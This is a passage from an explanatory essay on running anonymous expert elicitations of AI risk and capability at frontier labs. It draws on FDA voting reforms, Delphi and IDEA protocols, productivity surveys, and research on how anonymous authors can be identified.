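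Chan and Markou also offer a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. Members who know they won't see each other's votes have more reason to find out beforehand what the others think. After the reform, members shared the talking time more equally and directed more of their questions to one another. The discussions also covered a wider range of subjects, judging by how much the words in the transcripts varied in meaning. They estimate that this wider range explains a little over half of the fall in unanimous votes, and the rest is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

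If they are right, some of what Newham and Midjord count as copying results from narrower discussion. This would give a lab a reason to tell people before a meeting that they will answer privately at the end. People may then use the discussion to learn what their colleagues know instead of waiting to see which answer the group favours.

No committee kept the old system after the reform, so neither study has a control group. The FDA also made it harder for experts with financial ties to drug companies to serve, which Chan and Markou tried to adjust for. The scandal over Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004, may also have made experts more willing to object. Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, point out that the reform abolished both voting in turn and spoken votes, and argue that people have underestimated the effect of the second change. Members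 who voted aloud could qualify a "yes" or quietly reinterpret the question, which they can't do by pressing a button.

The evidence from medical device panels is less favourable to simultaneous voting. In *Blind Voting and PMA Advisory Panels*, Gibbs and Gibbs (2018) compared 37 votes before the change with 52 after it and did not find that the panels had become more divided. They date the change to 2010, whereas Chan and Markou, whose sample includes devices, date it to August 2007 for all committees.

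Simultaneous voting also can't undo the influence of the discussion before it. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined divided votes by the FDA's panel on circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005, some of which were simultaneous. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. One plausible reason is that early speakers shape the majority view before the vote, so dissenters tend to be people who spoke later.

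### When seeing other people's estimates helps

The drug committees mostly answered yes or no. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues studied numerical estimates in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a given year. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw the average of their group's answers, some saw every answer, and some saw nothing.

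When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate. A narrow range of estimates at a lab may therefore not mean that its staff have worked out the answer.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). They had 1,360 people make estimates online and revise them after seeing their connections' answers. In some groups everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one person was connected to everybody and so had far more influence than anyone else.

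In the groups with equal connections, the average estimate became more accurate as people revised their answers. The people furthest from the truth tended to change their answers most, which pulled the average towards it. In the groups with a central person, the average drifted towards that person's estimate. This helped if the central person's estimate lay on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and otherwise it made the average less accurate.

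Both studies found that people's answers converge when they see one another's. The studies differ on whether convergence improves the group's answer, and Becker and colleagues' experiment suggests that this depends partly on who has the most influence. A meeting in which everyone watches the chief scientist resembles the group with a central person. If a facilitator shows everyone all the answers without names, no one starts out at the centre. Both experiments used factual questions with known answers, and the participants' careers were not at stake.

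### Fear of speaking up at AI labs

No published study has measured how often staff at frontier AI labs hide their risk estimates from senior colleagues. The only evidence comes from disputes and press reports, which show more clearly that people disagree than that they keep quiet.

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to OpenAI, an investigation found the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with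 METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job.

These accounts don't establish which side is right. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, because people act on what they believe happened. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who shares that fear may also doubt a promise that an internal survey is anonymous.

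In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would put profits first or felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

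The report is good evidence that some staff rate the risks higher than they think their executives do. But people who talk to a journalist are not a random sample, so it can't show how common this view is. It also doesn't show that these staff had kept quiet at work, since the sources described a debate already going on inside the companies.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. The survey is weak evidence about risk estimates at frontier labs because it covered AI workers in general and its question combined safety with concerns about capability and accuracy. Someone who once let an inflated product claim pass would count towards the 82%.

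Of those who had stayed silent, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity. Anonymity could ease both fears, but employees would still have some stake in the answer.

Urfalino and Costa use a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham to explain why secrecy removes only some of the interests that can affect a voter. It removes those that depend on other people knowing how the voter voted, such as an engineer's fear of being dismissed for giving a high estimate. Other interests remain. An engineer who owns a large amount of company stock benefits from a profitable release even if the estimates are secret. Urfalino and Costa make the same point about doctors who own shares in drug companies.

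Secrecy also fails when everyone agrees, because a unanimous result reveals each person's answer. If all six members of a panel put a risk below 1%, their managers know that each of them did, even if the facilitator never reveals who gave which estimate.

### What leaders know that others don't

Leaders sometimes deserve extra influence because they have information that other panel members lack. A head of security may know about an attempted theft that the company has not disclosed to most staff, and a chief executive may know which safeguards the company will pay for. Without this information, the other members' independent estimates may all be wrong in the same direction.

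Tost and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant leader may do less harm, or even help, in a crisis, in work that needs close coordination, or when the leader knows much more than the rest of the team. Their experiments did not test the last case, and in the murder mystery the leader had fewer private clues than either teammate. The experiments also do not show that teams do better without a leader. 75% of the teams whose leader had not written about power solved the mystery, compared with roughly 55% to 60% of the teams without a leader, though the groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

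The drug committees also give a reason to be wary of excluding people who have a stake in the answer. Chan and Markou found that discussions ranged more widely when members had larger financial conflicts of interest. They suggest that the FDA admits such experts for their deep knowledge, and that these experts raise points others would miss. Senior people at an AI lab similarly have both expertise and a stake in the answer.

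A leader can give the group information without giving an estimate. In the example with fifteen people, the group does badly when an expert leader speaks first, because the others hear the leader's conclusion and stop using their own readings. If the leader instead describes the attempted theft or lists the safeguards the company has approved, the others can combine that information with what they already know. They can also question it, for example by asking whether engineers have tested the safeguards. The leader can still steer the group by choosing which facts to mention, but colleagues can challenge a selective account more easily than an estimate of 2% given without reasons.

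## Writing the questions and choosing the panel

An organiser can bias an elicitation before anyone gives an estimate, through the wording of the questions and the choice of panel.

### Making a question checkable

The question "Could this model replace an L4 within three months?" is too vague to answer well. Two people who agree on everything the model can do may still answer differently, because one says "yes" if the chance is 10% and the other only if it is 60%. A usable question specifies an event, a date and the conditions, and asks for a numerical probability.

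| Change | New wording | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Define the event | The model does at least as well as L4s on a random sample of 40 tasks that L4s did last quarter | "Replace" could mean doing the whole job, most of it, or only the well-defined parts |
| Fix the date | By 31 March 2027 | "Three months" could start at the model's release, on the day of the survey or when engineers begin work |
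| State the conditions | Four engineers spend the three months on scaffolding; the model gets only the help an L4 would get | Respondents no longer have to guess how hard the company will try |
| Ask for a number | Any probability from 0% to 100% | Answers of 1% and 40% no longer look the same |
| Choose the judges | Reviewers from outside the model's team, who don't know who did the work | Nobody can redefine success after seeing the result |

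The full question might then read:

> Four engineers will work on this model's scaffolding from January to March 2027. The model will then attempt a random sample of 40 tasks that L4s did last quarter, with only the help an L4 would get. Reviewers who don't know who did the work will grade both sets of results. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that they will accept at least as many results from the model as from the L4s?

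The definition of the event can change the answer a great deal. Anthropic later published a longer version of its Mythos Preview survey. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most respondents did not expect the model to fully replace an L4. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether it would manage ambiguous week-long tasks, and thought it would probably manage clearly scoped ones. If a question says only "replace", each respondent has to choose between these meanings, and the answers don't show which one they chose.

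If the company never assigns the four engineers, the question's conditions won't be met and nobody can score the forecasts. The lab can commit to running the test, or it can add a question whose answer will be known either way, such as how many of the 40 tasks the model will complete next month with its current scaffolding.

A precise question can also fail to measure the capability that matters. Staff told Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was poor at understanding the organisation's priorities when making trade-offs, and a set of 40 separate tasks would barely test that. The organiser therefore needs several questions and should write down beforehand how each relates to the capability threshold.

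When experts estimate a quantity, such as the number of tasks the model will complete, a single best guess doesn't show how sure they are. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts for the lowest realistic value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence (between 50% and 100%) that the range contained the true value. The organisers then rescaled all the ranges to 80% confidence so that the group could compare them. Two experts who both guess 24 tasks may have ranges of 22 to 26 and 8 to 36.

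### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

A panel can split a catastrophe into steps that are easier to judge. Take the earlier panel that put the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, one that nobody could have carried out without the model, at 2%. It might have reached that figure through four estimates for the year after release:

- an 80% chance that a capable criminal group tries to use the model for a major attack
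- a 50% chance that, if one tries, it gets past the safeguards
- a 25% chance that, if it gets past them, the model makes possible an attack that would otherwise have failed
- a 20% chance that, if such an attack succeeds, the damage reaches a billion dollars

The product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02. Splitting the estimate into steps shows where experts disagree, since two who both estimate 2% may have opposite views of the safeguards. It also lets the lab use evidence that is relevant to only one step, such as how often its own testers get past the safeguards.

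Errors multiply along with the estimates. If each of the four figures is 1.5 times its true value, the product is about five times too high (1.5 to the power of 4), and the true risk is about 0.4%. If the errors are independent and each is typically a factor of 1.5 in either direction, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.25. The errors will not cancel this way if the panel is too trusting of the company's engineering in general.

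Experts can also go wrong by ignoring the condition that the earlier steps succeeded. A group that gets past the safeguards is probably more skilled than one that doesn't. An expert who pictures an average group at the third step might say 25% when the right figure for a skilled group is 50%, which would halve the final risk estimate to 4%.

The number of steps matters too. Ten steps at 80% each give a product of 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%. If panel members are reluctant to go much above 80%, an organiser can make almost any risk look small by adding steps. A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Someone who steals a copy of the model doesn't need to get past the safeguards on the public version, so theft needs its own chain.

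As a quick check, the facilitator can also ask the experts for the overall probability directly. If the chain gives 2% but the same experts' direct estimate is 10%, the facilitator can ask them to look for a missing route or a misjudged step.

### What staff judge badly

Even a well-worded question fails if people can't know the answer. METR had doubts about Anthropic's survey partly because of METR's own randomised trial, which tested whether programmers could tell how much AI helped them.

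*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

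Outside experts were further off, even though they received detailed information about the study and could earn money for accurate forecasts. The 34 economists predicted an average reduction in time of 39%, and the 54 machine learning specialists, some of them from frontier labs, predicted 38%.

But the programmers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They had years of feedback on how long their work took, but almost none on how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or vice versa. An organiser can learn more from staff by asking about things they observe, such as where the model failed last week, than by asking how their work would compare without AI.

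The trial tested tools from early 2025 and can't show how much AI helps now. METR began a larger one in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect. In February, METR (2026) explained why these estimates were unreliable. More programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, because the people and tasks that AI would help most were the most likely to be missing.

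METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and tried to separate the speed of their work from its value. AI might let a researcher build an interactive chart thirty times as fast, but if the chart hardly matters to the project, the researcher's work is not much more valuable. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, even though METR had intended two of those questions to have roughly the same answer.

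Some evidence suggests that even the lower figures are too high. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public results that METR could check, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also over-represent people with strong views about AI.

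### The dispute over a fourfold gain

These problems affect the best-known figure of this kind, the roughly fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's technical staff reported from Mythos Preview. METR describes the source as a Slack poll of 130 people.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, objects that "productivity" could mean at least four things. The first is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The second is how much faster everyone would have to do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, for the company to do as well without AI. The third is how many extra employees would make up for losing AI, and the fourth is what share of the work AI does. An employee could honestly answer "four times" to the first question and "one and a half times" to the second,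 because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that the figure for the second meaning is about 1.55. He also disputes Anthropic's estimate, which implies that progress would double only after a gain of about 40 times. He assumes that, with computing power fixed, research speed rises with staff speed to the power of 0.55, and that two thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs. A true fourfold gain in staff speed would then make progress about 1.75 times as fast, and a gain of about 5.3 times would double it.

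Greenblatt considers any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. In his model, doubling requires a gain of about 21 times at an exponent of 0.3 and just under four times at 0.7. Even the larger gain is only about half of Anthropic's figure.

Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, estimated the increase in researchers' output from a count of code instead of a survey. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that nothing else became faster. In the simplest version of his model, a researcher's output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 after allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code.

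But AI may also write longer code to do the same job. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same function, which is Kwa's rough estimate from METR's first trial, the range falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. As in a chain of probabilities, one poorly known factor can move the estimate from above a twofold gain to below it. Kwa still thinks about 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate.

The figures of 1.55, 2.5 and 4 don't strictly contradict one another, because they measure different things and partly cover different months. Readers of the original system card could not tell which meaning Anthropic's staff had in mind. Greenblatt asked the company to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and Anthropic later released more about the survey.

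Greenblatt would rather survey employees who have thought carefully about these definitions than a representative sample. METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity. Both want to select for good judgement, so a lab needs a way to recognise it.

### Whether reputation predicts accuracy

Colleagues' opinions are a poor guide to how well an expert will answer questions in their field, according to a study by Burgman and colleagues. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants introduced themselves briefly, then privately scored themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer test questions. The questions were about facts in the group's field, and the organisers knew the answers.

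Participants largely agreed on who the experts were. The correlation between participants' scores for themselves and their peers' scores for them was between 0.68 and 0.94, even in workshops where most were strangers who had heard one another speak for about a minute. Participants with more years of experience got higher scores from their peers in every workshop.

These scores were weak predictors of who would be right. In the final round of answers, the six correlations between a person's standing and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12, where a negative figure means that the more respected people were more accurate. None was statistically significant, but five were negative, and each workshop had at most 25 people, too few to detect a modest relationship. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, is about −0.18, which would mean that standing accounts for roughly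 3% of the differences in accuracy.

The group's average answer was about as accurate as the answer of its most respected member, or more accurate. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify accurate people is to test them, which is the purpose of seed questions.

The study gives a lab little reason to fill a panel with its most senior people, and some reason to include a junior engineer who works with the model every day. It doesn't show that expertise is worthless, because nearly everyone in the workshops had some relevant training.

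### Size, fields, outsiders and shareholders

Averaging experts' estimates can help even when no single expert is reliable. *A lean method for selecting determinants when developing behavior change interventions* reports that individual experts could not accurately predict students' attitudes and perceptions, but that the average of their estimates came reasonably close.

A larger panel helps less when its members make similar errors. Suppose the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.3, because they read the same reports and talk to the same people. The typical error of a panel of *n* people is then √(0.3 + 0.7/*n*) times that of one person. That is 65% for six people and 57% for 24, and it cannot fall below 55%, however large the panel. For six people with more varied sources, whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, it is 50%. So once a panel has six or so members, adding people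 from other fields is likely to help more than adding colleagues from the same team.

The cyberattack chain suggests which fields the panel should draw from. Threat analysts know how criminal groups behave, evaluators know what the model can do, and insurers know how damage spreads. The whole panel can answer every step after the specialists have explained the evidence. If only the specialists in each step answered it, the estimate of whether the safeguards hold might come entirely from the engineers who built them.

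Outsiders can bring different information and don't depend on the lab for a career, but they need access to confidential material. METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report shows one way to arrange this. A small team at METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. If Anthropic had removed sensitive passages from the review, METR could have disclosed the removals. Anthropic also had the power to veto publication. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove sensitive passages but not block publication.

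That review took about seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April. A lab that has only days to judge a risk would need outsiders who had already signed the agreements and passed the security checks. Outsiders who depend on the lab for their next invitation may also hesitate to embarrass it. And independence doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the economists' forecasts in METR's trial show.

Staff who own shares in the company, like the drug experts with financial ties, may know too much to leave out. They may want the model to look powerful when the question is about its abilities and safe when the question is about harm, so the direction of their bias isn't obvious. The facilitator can ask members to declare their holdings in confidence and report the median estimate separately for people with and without a stake. On a panel of twelve, a small gap between the two medians could easily be due to chance,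 but a tenfold gap would be worth investigating.

### Steering the result in advance

METR's survey shows how much the organiser can influence the result. The same respondents gave a median of 1.4 or 3 depending on the question, so a company could get a low or a high figure by choosing the question, even if everyone answered honestly. It could also shift the result by inviting more people like METR's staff, or more enthusiasts. Anonymity and a second round can't correct this, because they apply only after the organiser has chosen the question and the panel.

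Burgman and colleagues recommend a formal and transparent process for choosing panels. In a lab, this could mean publishing the selection rules internally before anyone knows who will be chosen. The rules would state how many people to include, from which fields, with how much experience of the model, and how many from outside. Anthropic described the mix of roles in its Opus 4.6 survey, but not how it picked the 16 people.

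Having several teams nominate panelists makes it harder for one executive to assemble a friendly panel. The security, safeguards, research and policy teams could each propose more people than the panel needs, and the facilitator could choose from each list at random. This works poorly if all the team leaders report to the executive whose project is under review, so at least one list should come from someone who doesn't, such as an outside evaluator.

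Someone outside the chain of command should also review the wording before the questions go out. METR noticed the leading title and overly broad answer options in Anthropic's survey only after staff had answered. An earlier reviewer could have asked two or three people who weren't on the panel to explain each question in their own words. That might have revealed the confusion that Anthropic later found among its five positive respondents, before anyone knew which answers it would affect.

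The reviewer needs some power over the questions. If the organiser rejects a change, the reviewer could add an alternative version of the question, and the lab would publish the results of both. Greenblatt would prefer a third party to run the surveys, in a standard form across companies. No one has tested whether any of these safeguards makes a lab's estimates more accurate. The case for them is that they make it harder for anyone to choose the answer in advance and easier for others to notice if someone does.

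## Collecting private estimates and running a second round

Once an organiser has settled the questions and chosen the panel, each panellist has to answer before hearing what the others think. Panellists then need a way to learn from one another's evidence without knowing who holds which view.

### The classic Delphi

In a classic Delphi, the panellists deal only with the facilitator. Panels usually have five to 20 members, according to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of an online forecasting textbook. In the first round, everyone gets the same questions and returns an estimate with a rationale. The facilitator then writes a summary. If the question is how many of 40 tasks a new model will complete, the summary might give a median of 22, with half the answers between 18 and 27, and list the reasons for the low and high ones. In the second round, everyone reads the summary and either revises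 their estimate or resubmits it unchanged. The facilitator can repeat this until the group agrees closely enough, and then combines the final answers.

Stopping when the group agrees gives the facilitator some power over the result. It also gives tired panellists a reason to move towards the median to end the exercise. A lab can avoid both problems by announcing beforehand that there will be two rounds. Schifano and Niederberger (2025) mention this, along with face-to-face meetings, among the ways researchers modify the classic form.

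### The IDEA protocol

Panellists who communicate only through summaries can't easily find out what the others meant, which is why the IDEA protocol adds a discussion. Burgman and colleagues used a forerunner of the protocol in their workshops, partly to reduce the effect of dominant individuals, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, follow it for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe the steps:

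1. Investigate. After an opening meeting about the questions, panellists study them alone. They can consult any source and anyone outside the panel, but not one another. They then send in their first estimates and reasons.
2. Discuss. Everyone receives a graph of all the estimates, labelled with code names, and the comments. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low.
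3. Estimate. Everyone gives a second private estimate, with no obligation to agree.
4. Aggregate. The analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

Hemming and colleagues prefer to hold back background data until after the first estimates, because people may anchor on any number they see, even an irrelevant one. A lab can hold back last year's survey results until then, but panellists need to know from the start which safeguards to assume.

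Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, ran the procedure by email after an opening teleconference on 1 March 2016. Participants estimated 14 quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count on a short tow. The first graphs of their estimates went out on 18 March. For ten days participants sent comments to the facilitator, who circulated them daily. The second round closed on 4 April. Of the 76 people who gave first estimates, 58 stayed for the second round, and 45 of those changed at least one answer.

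The discussion exposed some plain mistakes. One participant had put the starfish count at 60 and corrected it to 0.6. Another had been wrong about where the reef was. In an example group from Hemming and colleagues' guide, the average fell from 10.16 to 0.32 after only three people revised their answers, and the divers later counted 0.14. The case shows how far a single misreading can move a small group's average, but one case can't show whether second rounds usually improve accuracy.

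### The four-part question

For a quantity, IDEA uses the same four questions as Burgman and colleagues' workshops, in a fixed order. With the 40 tasks, they would be:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest number the model could complete?
2. Realistically, what is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

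Experts give their lowest and highest values first so that they think about how things could turn out unusually badly or well. Someone who starts with a best guess of 24 may just add and subtract a little to get the range. The scale for the last answer starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth is probably outside the range, which people rarely mean.

The order seems to matter less than this reasoning suggests. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, had 550 people give either the range or the best guess first. Giving the range first made best guesses significantly more accurate in only one of nine comparisons, and it didn't widen the ranges. Pooling the study's three experiments showed a small benefit of just over a quarter of a standard deviation. The participants were members of the public,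 so experts might respond differently. If a lab needs the range anyway, it loses nothing by asking for it first.

The evidence is better for letting experts choose their own confidence level. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compared the four-part question with a three-part version in which the organisers set the level. The four-part version reduced overconfidence, though the size of the benefit was very uncertain.

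The analyst uses two formulas to rescale everyone's range to a common level. If *L*, *B* and *U* are the lowest value, best guess and highest value, *C* is the expert's confidence and *S* is the common level, then:

- new lowest value = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*
- new highest value = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 15 tasks, a highest of 30 and a best guess of 24, with 60% confidence in the range. To widen the range to 80% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, or 1.33. The lower distance grows from 9 tasks to 12 and the upper from 6 to 8, so the new range is 12 to 32. The best guess stays at 24. If the new highest value were above 40, the analyst would cut it to 40.

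This method is rough. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, each side of the range should grow by a factor of about 1.52, giving a range of roughly 10 to 33. Hemming and colleagues accept the approximation because the rescaled ranges are mainly meant to help the discussion, and they tell experts to correct any range that misstates their view.

Readers of the final report should also treat an "80%" range with caution. In experiments by Mandel and colleagues, rescaled 80% ranges contained the truth only 62% to 67% of the time. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found a rate of 68.1% among health and marine specialists.

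When estimating the probability of a single event, such as a billion-dollar cyberattack, experts using IDEA give only a lowest, a highest and a best estimate. They skip the fourth part, a confidence level for the range, because they would have to state how confident they were in their own degree of confidence. The analyst doesn't rescale these ranges because they have no stated confidence level.

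### Real-time Delphi

Real-time Delphi replaces the rounds with an online form that stays open for a set period. After answering a question, a panellist immediately sees the group's median, the spread of the answers and the reasons given so far. Panellists can change their answers as often as they like until the form closes. Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease described the method in 2006, after the US military's research agency had funded work on collecting judgements faster. A small group with laptops might finish in about 20 minutes.

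This speed has a drawback in a small panel, because the second person to answer sees a "group result" that is just the first person's estimate, and early respondents have less to read than later ones. A lab can fix this by hiding all results until everyone has answered once.

Some versions also flag any answer outside the middle half of the group and ask its author for further reasons. Up to half the panel will fall outside that range, however sensible their answers are. If only those people have to give further reasons, the easiest way for them to avoid the extra work is to move towards the median, so the form should ask everyone for reasons.

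### Hiding estimates from colleagues, managers and the facilitator

A promise of anonymity means little until the organiser says whom it covers.

| Hidden from | What this protects | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Other panellists | Freedom to contradict a senior colleague or change one's mind without embarrassment | Managers may still learn who said what from the facilitator or the company's systems |
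| Managers | Panellists' pay, promotion and jobs | A manager on the panel sees whatever the other panellists see |
| The facilitator | Panellists' identities if the facilitator leaks; fair treatment of their reasons in the summary | Nobody can match first and second estimates or score individuals later, unless panellists use code names |

Hemming and colleagues recommend code names, encrypted folders and a limit on how long the organisers store the data. A lab can go further by having one outsider keep the list of names and another run the discussion, so that the facilitator knows people only by their code names. If people keep the same code name throughout, anyone who identifies a person on one question can read that person's answers to all the others. New labels for each question in the graphs would prevent this.

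IDEA's discussion can also reveal who gave which estimate. A RAND researcher points out in i2insights' *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* (2023) that adding a discussion, usually in person, breaks the anonymity of a Delphi. RAND's online system, ExpertLens, is meant to preserve it. On a call, a panellist who spends ten minutes defending 40% has probably given that estimate. The facilitator can make estimates harder to guess by asking everyone to argue first for a high figure and then for a low one.

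An outside facilitator has less to fear from the lab's executives than an employee does. Hemming and colleagues allow one person to fill every role in an elicitation if there is no conflict of interest, but the executive who needs the estimate has such a conflict and shouldn't run the exercise. The outsider's contract should bar the company from demanding the names behind the estimates, and the forms should run on a system that the company's administrators can't read. The facilitator needs enough technical knowledge to notice when two rationales really contradict each other. They also need a rule for emergencies, such as a rationale that reveals an unreported break-in.

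### How people recognise an unsigned answer

*Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems* (Hayne, Pollard and Rice, 2003) tested how well group members can guess who wrote anonymous comments. In groups of three to five who already knew one another, 124 business students discussed workplace ethics through software that showed no names. They then guessed who had written each comment, and could skip any they weren't sure of. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 35% by chance, and jokes were the easiest to attribute.

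People are much worse at guessing who wrote what in larger groups. Hayne and Rice (1997), in *Attribution accuracy when using anonymity in group support systems*, studied seven groups of 13 to 26 members with a long working history. About 12% of guesses were right, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Most guesses in a panel of 16 would probably be wrong too, but wrong guesses can also do damage. A panellist may defer to an argument because it sounds like the chief scientist's, or a manager may blame the wrong person for an alarming estimate.

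The comments in these studies were on general topics. In a risk panel, perhaps only one of the 16 members has tested the safeguards against biological misuse, so a rationale that describes those tests effectively identifies its author. An estimate of 60% when everyone else is below 5% also points to whichever colleague has been warning about the risk for months.

AI models have made writing style a bigger threat to anonymity. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models unpublished, anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 reviews. On a sample of 2,000, giving it a list of 3,672 possible names raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. Someone trying to identify a lab's panelists from their writing would need a list of only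 16 names.

The model did this without any writing samples, so it depended on the person's public writing being in its training data. It identified none of the reviewers whose names it didn't recognise. Longer texts were easier to attribute, so a rationale could be harder, since it may be only a few sentences. But a lab has years of its employees' messages, which someone could give a model for comparison.

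### Paraphrasing, small groups and follow-up questions

Rewriting the rationales only partly hides who wrote them. When Desai and colleagues had one AI model disguise the style of another set of private reviews, the share that AI models attributed correctly in two other tests fell from about 41% to about 15%. The rewriting made little difference for research papers. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used profiles of people's writing habits to guide the rewriting, and cut a standard score for identifying authors by 60% to 70% on blogs and reviews.

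Changing the style of a text does not hide what its writer knows. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) showed an AI model only the title and abstract of each scientific paper, with five possible authors from the same field. The model picked the right author 42% of the time, while 20 researchers did so 11% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. Gloire and Mitra attribute the model's success to how researchers choose and frame their problems.

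The facilitator should split the rationales into separate points, rewrite them in the same plain style and merge any that several people made. If an argument depends on a fact that only one panellist knows, the organiser can ask that person's team to give it to the whole panel as background. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that facilitators can introduce bias when they condense comments, so each panellist should check the paraphrase of their points before it goes out. If the facilitator uses the lab's own AI model for the rewriting, the original texts may end up in logs that managers can read.

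Summary figures can also reveal individual answers. Suppose six people give an average of 10%, one drops out, and the other five average 2%. If nobody else changed their answer, the person who left must have said 50%, because 6 × 10 − 5 × 2 = 50. A lab can reduce this risk by reporting medians and by never reporting a figure for fewer than, say, five people. The minimum must also apply to any group whose figure can be calculated from the published ones. For example, publishing the average for all 16 panellists and for the 13 researchers among them reveals the average of the other three. No study shows that five is safe, and a larger minimum would protect people better but hide more differences between teams.

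Follow-up questions also need a rule to avoid the one-sided follow-up in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey. The simplest rule is to ask everyone or no one. Two of the reef questions proved ambiguous even though outside agencies had reviewed them, so the facilitator sent the clarified wording to all participants before the second round.

This rule is harder to apply to obvious slips. Hemming and colleagues advise analysts to check with experts who leave a box blank or enter a lowest value above their highest. An online form can run these checks automatically on every answer, so the facilitator has no reason to contact someone merely because their estimate is surprising.

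### What to do with the leader

A leader who takes part under their own name brings back the deference that the procedure is meant to remove. An unnamed estimate from the leader counts for no more than anyone else's if the weights are equal, but colleagues may recognise a well-known view, and some will wonder whether each high or low estimate is the boss's. The leader can also read everyone's estimates and rationales. Hayne and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that influential people may find anonymous messages threatening and try harder to work out who wrote them.

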